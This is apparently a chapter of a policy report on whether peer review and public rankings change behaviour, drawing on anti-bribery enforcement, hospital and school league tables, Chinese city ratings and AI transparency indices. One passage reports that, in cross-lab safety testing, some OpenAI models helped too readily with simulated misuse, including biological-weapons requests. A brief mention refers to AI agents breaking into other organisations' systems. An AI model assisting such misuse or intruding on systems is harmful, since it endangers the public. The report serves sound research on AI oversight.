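The sequence fits the argument for publicity well. The group made a specific demand and escalated when Britain did not comply, and its last threat gave companies that had never bribed anyone a reason to want a better law. But the BAE affair had also caused an outcry at home, and the law reform advisers were already working on a new bill. The peer review probably sped up the Act and made it stronger. It is less likely that the review would have produced the Act without the scandal, since years of earlier criticism had not.

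### Did companies bribe less?

A country can pass a good law without making its companies less corrupt. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) used surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam to test whether companies changed their behavior. About 59% of foreign investors there came from countries that had signed the convention, mainly Japan and South Korea. Most of the others came from places such as Taiwan, China and Singapore, which had not signed.

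Researchers could not simply ask firms whether they had paid bribes, because Phase 3 made punishment at home more likely and so gave firms from signatory countries more reason to lie or stay silent. On an ordinary question about unofficial payments, the share of signatory firms refusing to answer rose from about 26% to 33%, and a researcher might easily have mistaken their silence for honesty.

Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. They split the firms at random into two groups and showed each a list of things a firm might do to get its business licence. One group saw three harmless items, such as hiring a local law firm. The other saw the same three plus paying an "informal charge" to speed things up. Each firm reported only how many items applied to it, so an answer of "two" did not reveal whether it had paid a bribe.

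The first group reported 1.629 items on average and the second 1.882. Because chance alone had decided which list a firm saw, the difference of 0.253 is an estimate of the share that had paid, about 25%. The method cannot identify any individual briber, but it can compare groups:

| Firms' home countries | Paid a bribe, entered Vietnam before Phase 3 | Paid a bribe, entered after it began | Change |
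|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 30% | about 22% | −8 points |
| Non-signatories | 21% | about 27% | +6 points |

After adjusting for differences such as industry and size, Jensen and Malesky estimate that signatory firms' bribery fell by 19.3 points relative to that of non-signatory firms. Most of that difference comes from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by non-signatory firms in the same calculation. Signatory firms' own rate fell by only about 5 points.

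Whether the true effect is nearer 5 or 19 points depends on what the signatory firms would have done without Phase 3. Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization, and observers thought corruption was growing as foreign money came in. Without Phase 3, signatory firms might well have bribed more too, which would put the effect nearer 19. But if the other firms bribed more because their competitors had stopped, they are a poor comparison group, and the 19.3 points exaggerate how much the signatory firms changed.

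The improvement came mainly from firms whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one case of foreign bribery in the previous year. Their bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to non-signatories, which implies a fall of about 8 points in their own rate. Firms from signatory countries with no enforcement bribed about as often as before. These estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the two groups of signatories could be partly due to chance. The gap was much wider when Jensen and Malesky compared firms from the same home country before and after 2010. In that comparison, bribery fell relative to non-signatories by 35 points with some enforcement and by only 3 points without it.

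British firms fit the pattern. Their estimated rate fell from 45% to 24% after the Bribery Act, though they made up a small part of the sample.

The firms most relevant to a publicity-only body are those that had no punishment to fear at home. Jensen and Malesky argue that concern for their reputation kept these firms from bribing more when their competitors did. Comparing firms from Japan and South Korea with firms from Taiwan and Singapore supports this argument. All four are rich Asian exporters, and Taiwan stayed outside the convention largely because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations. Yet bribery by Japanese and South Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to bribery by Taiwanese and Singaporean firms, even though the Japanese and South Korean governments punished almost no one.

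Fear of American prosecution could also explain the result. The United States often prosecutes foreign companies under its own bribery law, so a Korean firm could expect an American fine even if nobody in Seoul was investigating. The experiment does not separate this fear from concern about reputation.

It may also have missed some bribes. The list counted hiring a local firm as harmless, although companies sometimes pay bribes through intermediaries. A company that stopped paying officials directly and had a consultant pay them instead would have appeared to stop bribing. For kickbacks on government contracts, the survey had no usable figures from before 2010, and the results were too weak for a firm conclusion.

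### Bribes that moved to other companies

The rise among non-signatory firms puzzled Jensen and Malesky, who had not predicted it. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) later tested the obvious explanation, that these firms took over business their more cautious rivals could no longer win with bribes. The paper calls this leakage, by analogy with factories that move to countries with weaker pollution rules.

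Crippa and colleagues collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019, but kept only the 658 that first came to light outside the briber's home country. Counting every case would have made the most diligent governments look the most corrupt, since they find the most cases.

After a country entered Phase 3, bribery by its companies fell relative to bribery by companies from countries that had not. Six years later, the relative fall was about one case per country per year, compared with an average of 0.74 cases before Phase 3. Phase 2 had no detectable effect, although it also involved visits and published reports. The likely reason for the difference is that Phase 3 coincided with far more punishment, as members enforced 259 cases in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years after. The fall in bribery therefore cannot be credited to peer review alone.

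To look for leakage, the researchers compared markets where companies from the two groups of countries competed very little with markets where they competed fiercely. Where competition was low, they assumed that the whole effect came from reviewed companies bribing less. Where it was highest, the gap between the groups widened almost three times as much. They attributed the extra widening to unreviewed companies bribing more. If they are right, that increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction, and the convention made bribery worse in the most competitive markets.

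That calculation depends on the reviewed companies cutting bribery equally everywhere. If they had already been paying more bribes in competitive markets, they also had more to cut there, and some of the apparent leakage would be real improvement. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size because it matches the Vietnamese surveys, which used a completely different method.

### A questionnaire without examiners

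The OECD already runs a scheme for AI developers that looks a little like the start of a peer review. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD has hosted a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their practices, including how they identify risks, secure their models and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

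Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in April 2025. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not. Many of the other participants were Japanese technology and telecommunications companies that do not compete at the frontier.

Nobody examines the answers as the Working Group would. The OECD does not check whether they are true, no examiners visit, and no other company asks follow-up questions. Nobody votes on a report or makes recommendations that the company has to answer. When the OECD compared the first answers in September 2025, it described common practices and did not grade the companies. A company that does not take part mainly risks having its absence noticed.

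The scheme still has some value. Participants all answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare the answers, and a company that has publicly described a practice will find it more awkward to drop. But the Working Group also started with questionnaires and legal texts, and the evidence of changed conduct comes from after 2010, when it turned to enforcement. If the Hiroshima scheme develops as slowly, it will reach that stage in the mid-2030s.

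The OECD could speed this up by appointing two examiners for each company, publishing their questions and listing the major developers that declined to take part. This would need the G7's agreement, and it might drive away some of the companies that now volunteer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a more direct form of peer review by running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so the other could test more freely. They published the results that August.

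Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with simulated misuse, including requests related to drugs and biological weapons. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer up to 70% of the time on questions designed to provoke invented facts. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes.

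Both companies published results that flattered the other, so neither simply used the exercise as advertising. Anthropic also criticised models that OpenAI was still selling. Experts at a rival also know where to look for faults, because they have seen similar ones in their own models.

But the exercise covered much less than a Working Group review. The models were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. The testers did not see the other company's internal records or check whether it was following its safety framework. Neither company had to answer recommendations by a deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out and said it was better on several of the problems, but OpenAI would have wanted to fix those anyway.

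A developer could also withdraw access. Weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but a developer in a worse dispute might not.

### Could developers review one another?

The Working Group's examiners are mostly public officials. They assess how another government treats its companies, and they do not work for those companies' competitors. If OpenAI's staff reviewed Anthropic, they would be assessing a competitor of their own employer.

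Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. Testing a public model reveals little that a paying customer could not discover, but judging whether a company is developing AI safely may require access to its training methods, unreleased results and plans. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show a rival the evidence it redacted from METR's report. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, and often give sensitive files to a "clean team" whose members cannot work on competing products for some time. AI developers could lend staff to a neutral secretariat on similar terms. However, a researcher who had seen a rival's methods might be unable to return to an ordinary job for a year, which is a long time in a field that changes so quickly.

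Competition law is less of an obstacle to peer reviews that can only publish than to those that can block a release. American and European law restrict agreements between competitors that limit output, and can also restrict exchanges of sensitive information about prices or future products. A company that tests a rival's public model and publishes the results runs little legal risk. Companies would run much more risk if they agreed not to release models without each other's approval, even if their motive was safety. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by approving a scheme in advance or by having an official attend the meetings.

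Critics of peer review worry most about leniency. Two companies that review each other every year can each retaliate for a harsh report by writing one, so both may learn to be gentle. Governments face the same temptation. In the UN's review of states by states, Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that strategic partners criticise each other less, though the criticism they do make carries more weight. The Working Group limits the problem by being large, rotating its examiners and having permanent staff help draft every report. Three developers would be enough for a basic rotation, in which the first reviews the second, the second the third, and the third the first. No company would then review its own reviewer, although all three might still prefer to be lenient.

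Rivals can also be too harsh, since a damning report might win them customers. Publishing the tests in full would help, because the reviewed company or a body such as METR could repeat them. Repetition would not correct a biased selection, so the secretariat should choose most of the tests.

Even a fair and candid review might put pressure on the wrong people. Developers would presumably send safety researchers, who already share many of the reviewers' concerns and might feel a colleague's criticism strongly. But executives decide whether to delay a release, and they would be much like the finance ministers who never went to Paris. A peer review of developers would therefore need an equivalent of the mission to ministers, such as a right to present serious findings to the full board.

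Peer review would also have to include the companies that customers could switch to. Suppose that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed one another strictly and each independently decided to withhold a hazardous capability. Customers who wanted it could turn to Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer, and competition between models is at least as intense as in the markets where Crippa and colleagues found the most leakage. Some improvements would not leak in this way. If a developer monitors its AI agents better, fewer of them will break into other organisations' systems, whatever its rivals do. Peer review among a few willing developers is therefore more promising for such safeguards than for restraint about what to build or sell.

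## What makes a ranking work: evidence from hospitals, schools, states and companies

The OECD's examiners report on one country at a time, so a reader who wants to know whether France enforces its bribery law better than Italy has to read two long reports. A ranking lets readers make that kind of comparison at a glance. It gives each organisation a single number or position alongside those of its rivals, and is usually republished on a known date.

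Ranking organizations regularly can make a bad finding more damaging to them. People remember and repeat a number more easily than a long report. A hospital can't easily blame the difficulty of surgery when the hospital across town does it more safely. Managers who know the ranking will be repeated also have a deadline for improving, and they may get better press if they meet it.

### Grades, ranks and pass marks

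The same scores can be published as grades, ranks or pass/fail results, and the choice affects who has a reason to improve. An absolute grade compares an organisation with a fixed standard, while a rank compares it with its rivals. A pass or fail shows only whether it reached a minimum score. The table shows five invented hospitals in two successive years. A score of at least 80 earns an A, at least 65 a B, at least 50 a C, and anything lower a D. The pass mark is 60.

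| Hospital | Score | Grade | Rank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 82 → 84 | A → A | 1 → 1 | pass → pass |
| East | 74 → 75 | B → B | 2 → 2 | pass → pass |
| South | 66 → 68 | B → B | 3 → 4 | pass → pass |
| West | 58 → 70 | C → B | 4 → 3 | fail → pass |
| Harbour | 35 → 50 | D → C | 5 → 5 | fail → fail |

Harbour improved the most, but only its grade shows it. South got better and dropped a place.

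A rank rewards doing better than others in the group. That keeps some pressure on North, which could lose its lead, but it gives Harbour no credit for its work, and the best performer in a bad group still comes first. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps. West and South are two points apart in the second year, a difference that could easily be measurement error.

A pass mark mainly motivates organisations just below the line. West had a strong reason to improve, East had almost none, and Harbour might reasonably have given up. Grades let everyone succeed, but an organisation in the middle of a band can keep its grade without improving, and the grader has to decide how hard an A should be to get.

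Many real schemes mix rankings with grades or pass marks. Newspapers ranked English schools by the share of pupils who got at least five good exam passes, so each school's rank depended on a pass mark for its pupils. The AI Safety Index's letter grades also serve as a rough ranking.

### A public report, a private report or none

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care together, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, cardiac care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals in a coloured band at the top of the page and the worst at the bottom.

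*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) used this report to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information. The study randomly assigned the other 98 general hospitals in Wisconsin to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. If hospitals only needed to learn about their problems, they should have responded to a private report as strongly as to a public one.

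About nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve:

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |

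The last row covers only 34 hospitals, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The main weakness is that the 24 public-report hospitals were not a random sample. They resembled the others in size and past performance, but the Alliance had been pressing them about quality for some time, which may have made them more willing to act. Another weakness is that the hospitals reported their own efforts.

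Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, then checked whether patients had fared better over two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with poor maternity scores, only one still had a poor score at the end. In the private-report group, about two-thirds of the poor scorers still scored poorly, as did almost as many in the group with no report. Regression to the mean should have helped all three groups, so it can't explain the difference.

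The evidence for the average hospital is less convincing. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and how variable the scores were, the public-report and private-report groups improved by about the same amount, because one large regional hospital's rating fell after the public report. The advantage of publicity reappeared when they excluded that hospital, but an exclusion made after seeing the results is weak support. The study is good evidence that publicity made hospitals try harder and helped the worst of them, but only modest evidence that it improved maternity care overall.

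Hibbard and colleagues looked at 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients towards better-rated hospitals. Among people who had seen the report, only 4% soon used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Changing hospital often meant changing doctor, because most local doctors worked with only one hospital.

But people remembered which hospitals had done badly. Before the report, 40% of those surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, and two years later 46% could. This fits what hospital managers had predicted, that the report would affect their public image but not their market share. A ranking can therefore work without a customer boycott. Hospitals also rely on donors, recruits and the goodwill of doctors, and their managers presumably dislike being known for injuring mothers.

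The hospitals in the public report were also the most hostile to it, rating the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, against 2.6 in the private-report group. Those with the worst maternity scores were the most dismissive. The publicly reported hospitals acted on the report anyway, so an organisation's complaints about a ranking are a poor guide to whether it works.

Hibbard and colleagues credit three features of the report: it reached a wide public, the hospitals expected another one, and readers could see immediately who was best and worst. This is informed judgement, since the experiment didn't include a public report without those features. The Alliance never published a second report, but when the researchers surveyed the hospitals, three-quarters of the low scorers predicted a better result next time, so expecting one may have been enough.

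### Wales drops its league tables

From 1992, annual tables showed the exam results of secondary schools in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into rankings. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables, while England continued. In both countries, pupils kept taking GCSE exams at 16 and inspectors kept visiting schools.

*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones. The share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above rose from 46.4% to 54.7% in the English schools and from 49.8% to 54.6% in the Welsh ones. The English rise was 3.5 percentage points larger, or 3.4 after adjusting for pupils' earlier results, school spending and other factors. Welsh pupils also lost about two GCSE grades each, equivalent to doing one grade worse in two subjects.

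Wales had removed only the official comparison of every school with every other. A Welsh school could still publish its own results, and 12 of the 17 secondary schools in Cardiff did; the other five had below-average results. Local authorities still received the figures and questioned weak schools about them. The Welsh case is therefore unusually direct evidence that comparison itself matters.

As in Wisconsin, the weakest performers had the most to gain from publicity. Among schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier attainment, the loss was 7.3 points. Burgess and colleagues found no clear effect in the top quarter. The loss was about as large where schools had few local competitors, so parents' choice of other schools probably explains little of it. The researchers suspect that head teachers feared public embarrassment.

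The study compares only two countries, so anything else that slowed Welsh schools after 2001 would look like an effect of the missing tables. The estimated loss grew from 0.6 points in 2004 to 6.3 in 2006, then shrank to 3.7 in 2008. England introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007, which may explain some of that peak, though Burgess and colleagues think the contribution was small. English schools also lose funding when they lose pupils, so poor results in the tables could reduce their income. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, the study helped persuade Wales to reverse its policy in 2011.

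### Fifty Chinese cities

The best-designed test comes from China, where national law requires city governments to publish information about pollution, such as which factories have broken the rules. Many cities publish much less than the law requires. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese nonprofit, scores cities' disclosure from 0 to 100, with 60 points for full compliance with the law.

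In *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They paired cities with similar scores and randomly chose one city in each pair to have its score published. The other 25 cities did not know they were being scored.

Both groups started at about 40 points. A year later the publicly rated cities averaged 48.8 and the others 41.5, a gap of about 7 points that persisted into the second year. The true effect may be larger, because unrated cities also improved when another city in their province was rated. But the researchers had chosen these cities because they seemed likely to respond.

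Air quality also improved, even though the ratings covered only what cities disclosed and a city could have scored well by publishing terrible pollution figures. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same cities until 2020. Fine-particle pollution fell by 9.6% relative to the unrated cities, and satellite data confirmed the improvement. Local governments carried out 90% more inspections. Factories broke emission limits on about 37% fewer days, though that estimate is imprecise, and the improvement came from the factories with the worst records.

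This is a large effect for a cheap intervention, but ordinary citizens seem to have had little to do with it. Anderson and colleagues found no general rise in social media posts or news stories about pollution in the rated cities. Only five of the ten officials they interviewed in those cities had heard of the index, but all ten were under orders from higher levels of government to disclose more.

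The researchers therefore think that the ratings mainly helped those higher levels to check on cities. In their model, the chance that a city disobeys settles at

*c* / (*e* × *δ*)

where *c* is what it costs the central government to check, *δ* is the harm it suffers from public discontent when a city disobeys, and *e* measures how much of that harm it can undo by stepping in. The centre checks only if it expects to find enough disobedience to repay the cost. If someone else's rating makes checking 20% cheaper, checking pays off at a lower rate of disobedience, and the rate falls by 20%.

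The model assumes that the centre can punish officials, for instance by denying them promotion, severely enough to outweigh what they gain by disobeying. The nonprofit could only publish, but its most important reader, the centre, could end a mayor's career. Scores for what AI developers disclose have no reader with similar power over the developers unless a government decides to use them.

### Companies with poor environmental ratings

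Companies have no such superior, but some respond to ratings too. KLD, an American agency, rated large companies for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used an expansion in KLD's coverage to study how newly rated companies responded. Those with poor ratings then cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

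As the decision rule predicts, companies responded most strongly when they could improve cheaply or had more to gain, for instance in heavily regulated industries. Regression to the mean could explain part of the improvement.

Praise may even do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies let their performance slip after receiving favourable ratings. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the "concerns" KLD listed summarised a company's environmental record fairly well, but the "strengths" did not accurately predict its later pollution. A ranker may do more good by documenting failures carefully than by giving awards.

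Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated manufacturers cut emissions further when more of their peers were also rated, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The ratings could also influence unrated companies, much as OSHA's press releases influenced employers near the ones they named.

### The rise and capture of Doing Business

The most influential ranking of governments was probably the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which measured the time and money needed for tasks such as starting a company or getting a building permit. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the annual report grew from covering 133 countries to 190. The Bank had published the data for several years before it began to rank countries in the mid-2000s. In 2005, Bank staff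 explained why they wanted a single rank: "As in sports, once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

Many governments did want to rise in the ranking. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, copied the method by ranking Indian states, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in the five years to 2019.

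Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found in *The Power of Ranking* that reforms accelerated after the World Bank began publishing country ranks, and that governments reorganised their bureaucracies to climb. This is a correlation, and many governments were deregulating in those years for other reasons. The evidence that ranks influence investors is stronger, because it comes from an experiment in which showing professional investors a country's rank changed how they judged its investment opportunities. Officials therefore had some reason to believe that a better rank would attract money.

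Some governments also had a more direct incentive, because the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used parts of the index when choosing which countries to fund.

The index could get countries to change their rules without improving them. It mostly rewarded countries for having fewer and cheaper procedures, whether or not a procedure protected anyone. In the 2020 version of their study, Doshi and colleagues acknowledge continuing questions about the index's accuracy and about what countries gave up for a high rank. A country's rank could also change because the Bank had changed its method. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because such changes had lowered its rank although its business rules had hardly worsened.

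The Bank suspended the ranking in August 2020 over irregularities in the data and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 WilmerHale reported that senior Bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition, and the Bank abolished the ranking that month. China had been about to fall to 85th place, but staff changed some of its data and it stayed at 78th. At the time the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale also described changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, which moved it ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and now led the International Monetary Fund, denied pressing anyone to alter data, and the Fund's board kept her in her job.

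This was capture, in which those who are ranked gain influence over the ranking. The Bank was vulnerable to this because the governments it ranked were also its shareholders, and some paid it for advice on improving their scores. Using a single rank made the problem worse, because the 190 countries were so close together that a small change to the data could move one several places, and a fall of seven places was embarrassing enough to be worth preventing.

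Capture is also a sign that a ranking matters, because people have little reason to corrupt one that has no influence. Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first appeared in 2024 with separate scores for three areas and no overall rank. Governments therefore have less to gain from manipulating the results, but ministers probably have less reason to care about them.

### Twenty drug companies, scored every two years

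The Access to Medicine Index is the closest precedent in structure for the rankings of AI developers. Roughly every two years since 2008, a Dutch nonprofit, the Access to Medicine Foundation, has scored 20 of the world's largest drug companies on what they do for patients in poorer countries, including research on neglected diseases, pricing and licences for cheaper copies. Governments and charities, including the Gates Foundation, pay for the index, and the companies do not.

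Like the AI graders, the foundation has no comparison group and depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. But it has an organised audience, since large investors have publicly backed the index and use it in discussions with the companies.

The companies pay attention to the ranking. They supply data, advertise good results and make senior managers responsible for access. The foundation has also reported progress, such as more companies planning for access in poorer countries while a drug is still in development. But campaigners, global health funds and governments were pressing for the same things, and the foundation has revised its method between editions. The order at the top barely moved for a long time. GSK came first in all eight editions up to 2022, and Novartis overtook it in 2024.

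No study appears to have isolated the effect of the index on patients, and one trial shows why the existence of company programmes is a poor substitute for that evidence. In 2015 Novartis began offering poorer countries a set of medicines for chronic diseases at a dollar per treatment per month. The index gives credit for this kind of scheme, and a company could earn points for one long before anyone knew whether it worked. Peter Rockers and colleagues tested the Novartis programme in a randomised trial in eight Kenyan counties. Health facilities were more likely to stock two of the medicines, but the programme had little effect overall in its first year.

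The index is evidence that a small nonprofit can keep 20 powerful companies answering its questions for more than 15 years and make a neglected subject part of their routine management. It is unknown whether the index has brought medicine to many people who would otherwise have gone without.

### The features that recur

Researchers have seldom tested the features of a ranking one at a time, so the support for them is uneven:

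- Comparable results have the most direct support, from Wales, where schools' individual results often remained available and the official comparison disappeared. Sharkey and Bromley's finding about rated peers points the same way.
- Ease of understanding rests mainly on the Wisconsin report, with its ordered list and coloured band. Hibbard and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which people gave more weight to quality data when they could easily tell good performers from bad.
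- A ranking must be widely seen, or at least seen by the right people. The Alliance put its report in the local newspaper and sent it to employees' homes. In China a much smaller audience was probably enough, because it controlled promotions.
- Repetition is plausible but poorly tested. The Chinese cities kept their lead through a second round of ratings, while the Wisconsin hospitals improved without ever receiving a second report.
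- Independence from the rated organisations matters most once a ranking has influence, as Doing Business showed. It does not require refusing to talk to them. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards in 11 American communities and found that some had little impact because employers and hospitals fought over the goals, the methods and whether to publish at all.
- The improvement must be within the target's reach. Chatterji and Toffel found the strongest response where companies had cheap ways to improve. In a later Wisconsin scheme, doctors' groups said they could act on some of the published measures but not all, according to the Commonwealth Fund, and so had to choose among them.

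A ranking that combines cheap and expensive changes into one total may not bring about the expensive ones, because a sensible manager will make the cheap changes first and may never need the others to score well. Publishing a separate score for the expensive change would at least keep it visible.

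## What AI developers did after being scored or called out

Researchers could measure the effect of some hospital and city rankings by comparing the hospitals and cities that were ranked with those that were left out. The best-known AI study with a similar comparison dates from 2018 and covers software that analyses faces, a much simpler product than a frontier model.

### Companies named and not named

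In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' software classified faces as male or female in photographs of members of parliament. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's program made no errors and IBM's almost none.

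Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days, and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, took 190.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019.

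| Company | In the first audit? | Error on all faces, 2017 → 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | unknown → 6.6% | unknown → 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | unknown → 8.7% | unknown → 31.4% |

In 2018 the error rates of Amazon and Kairos were roughly what the named companies' had been a year earlier. This is good evidence that the audit mattered, but it is weakened by the lack of 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also had specific reasons for choosing these two companies, rather than picking them at random. Amazon was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit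 when they announced their new versions, which partly makes up for these weaknesses.

Amazon's later record strengthens the case. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019, after Amazon had also gone through a public audit and released an update. The gap in gender classification accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was a quarter of a percentage point for Microsoft, half a point for Amazon and 19 points for Clarifai, which nobody had audited.

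The improvement was narrow. When the same programs estimated people's ages, Microsoft's and Amazon's both had gaps of about 29 points, again to the disadvantage of darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suspect that companies fix only the tasks they have been publicly tested on. Without earlier age results to compare, we can't tell whether the companies neglected the age task or found it harder to fix.

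This was an easy case for publicity. The audit produced a single embarrassing number that any customer could check by buying access to the software. The companies said better training photographs were an important part of the fix, and these made the product more accurate overall, so the net cost may have been close to zero or even negative. Three competitors appeared in the same table, and none would have wanted to be last to fix the problem.

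One company, IBM, used its own measure. It announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, counting only answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17%.

Limiting facial recognition sales to the police was a more expensive change that took longer and needed more than an audit. Civil rights groups had cited the findings in asking companies to stop these sales. The companies acted in June 2020, more than two years after the first audit came out and within weeks of the start of mass protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police forces until a federal law governed the technology.

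### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers have scored AI developers three times on how much they disclose. They use 100 yes-or-no indicators about a company's main foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, its risks, and how people use it. A company earns a point for publishing information, even if it is unflattering.

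The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed their method each time, so these scores are not enough to conclude that publicity worked for a few months and then stopped.

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information about ten developers. For the second, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. Two of the original ten, Cohere and Inflection, declined. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the process, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those disclosures, the average would have been about 44.

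Those 14 points are therefore the best evidence that the index changed anything. AI21 Labs and the business software company Writer, for example, published the carbon emissions from training their models for the first time. The other seven points of the rise could have come from the new mix of companies or from finding information that the researchers had missed in their first search. When they later had an AI agent repeat their searches on six companies, it found relevant information they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

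A bad earlier score seems to have made little difference. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, but their average published score in 2024 was almost the same as that of the six newcomers, at about 58 points for each group. In the face-analysis study, by contrast, the companies that the auditors had not named lagged far behind those they had.

This comparison suggests that a direct request, with a published score to follow, was about as effective as an earlier low score. It does not show that publicity was useless, because the newcomers had seen the first edition and had agreed to take part. Some of the gain may have come from making disclosure easier. An employee who receives 100 specific questions from Stanford can take them to colleagues, and several companies set up internal procedures for answering them.

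Scores rose far more on some topics than on others. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), gave companies an average of 17% both for information about computing power and for information about the people who prepare training data. By 2024 the averages were 51% and 50%. The rise for data workers is partly an artefact, because three developers scored well by disclosing that they employed no outside data workers, and the rest averaged 36%. Scores for explaining how a model should behave and how the company enforces those rules rose from 23% to 69%, and a company could earn those points by writing down a policy it already had.

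Access to training data, by contrast, fell from 20% to 7%. A company that lets outsiders see its data may reveal that it has used copyrighted, private or even illegal material. That could be extremely expensive, even if describing the data takes only a few pages. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

### Why transparency scores fell in 2025

For the third edition, the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They added 55 new ones and modified the rest, often making them stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in this edition it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also added companies that disclose little, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and prepared reports themselves for six companies that did not submit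 one.

Following the same companies removes one of these problems. Six have been in all three editions. The scores come from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the changes they report between editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
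| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

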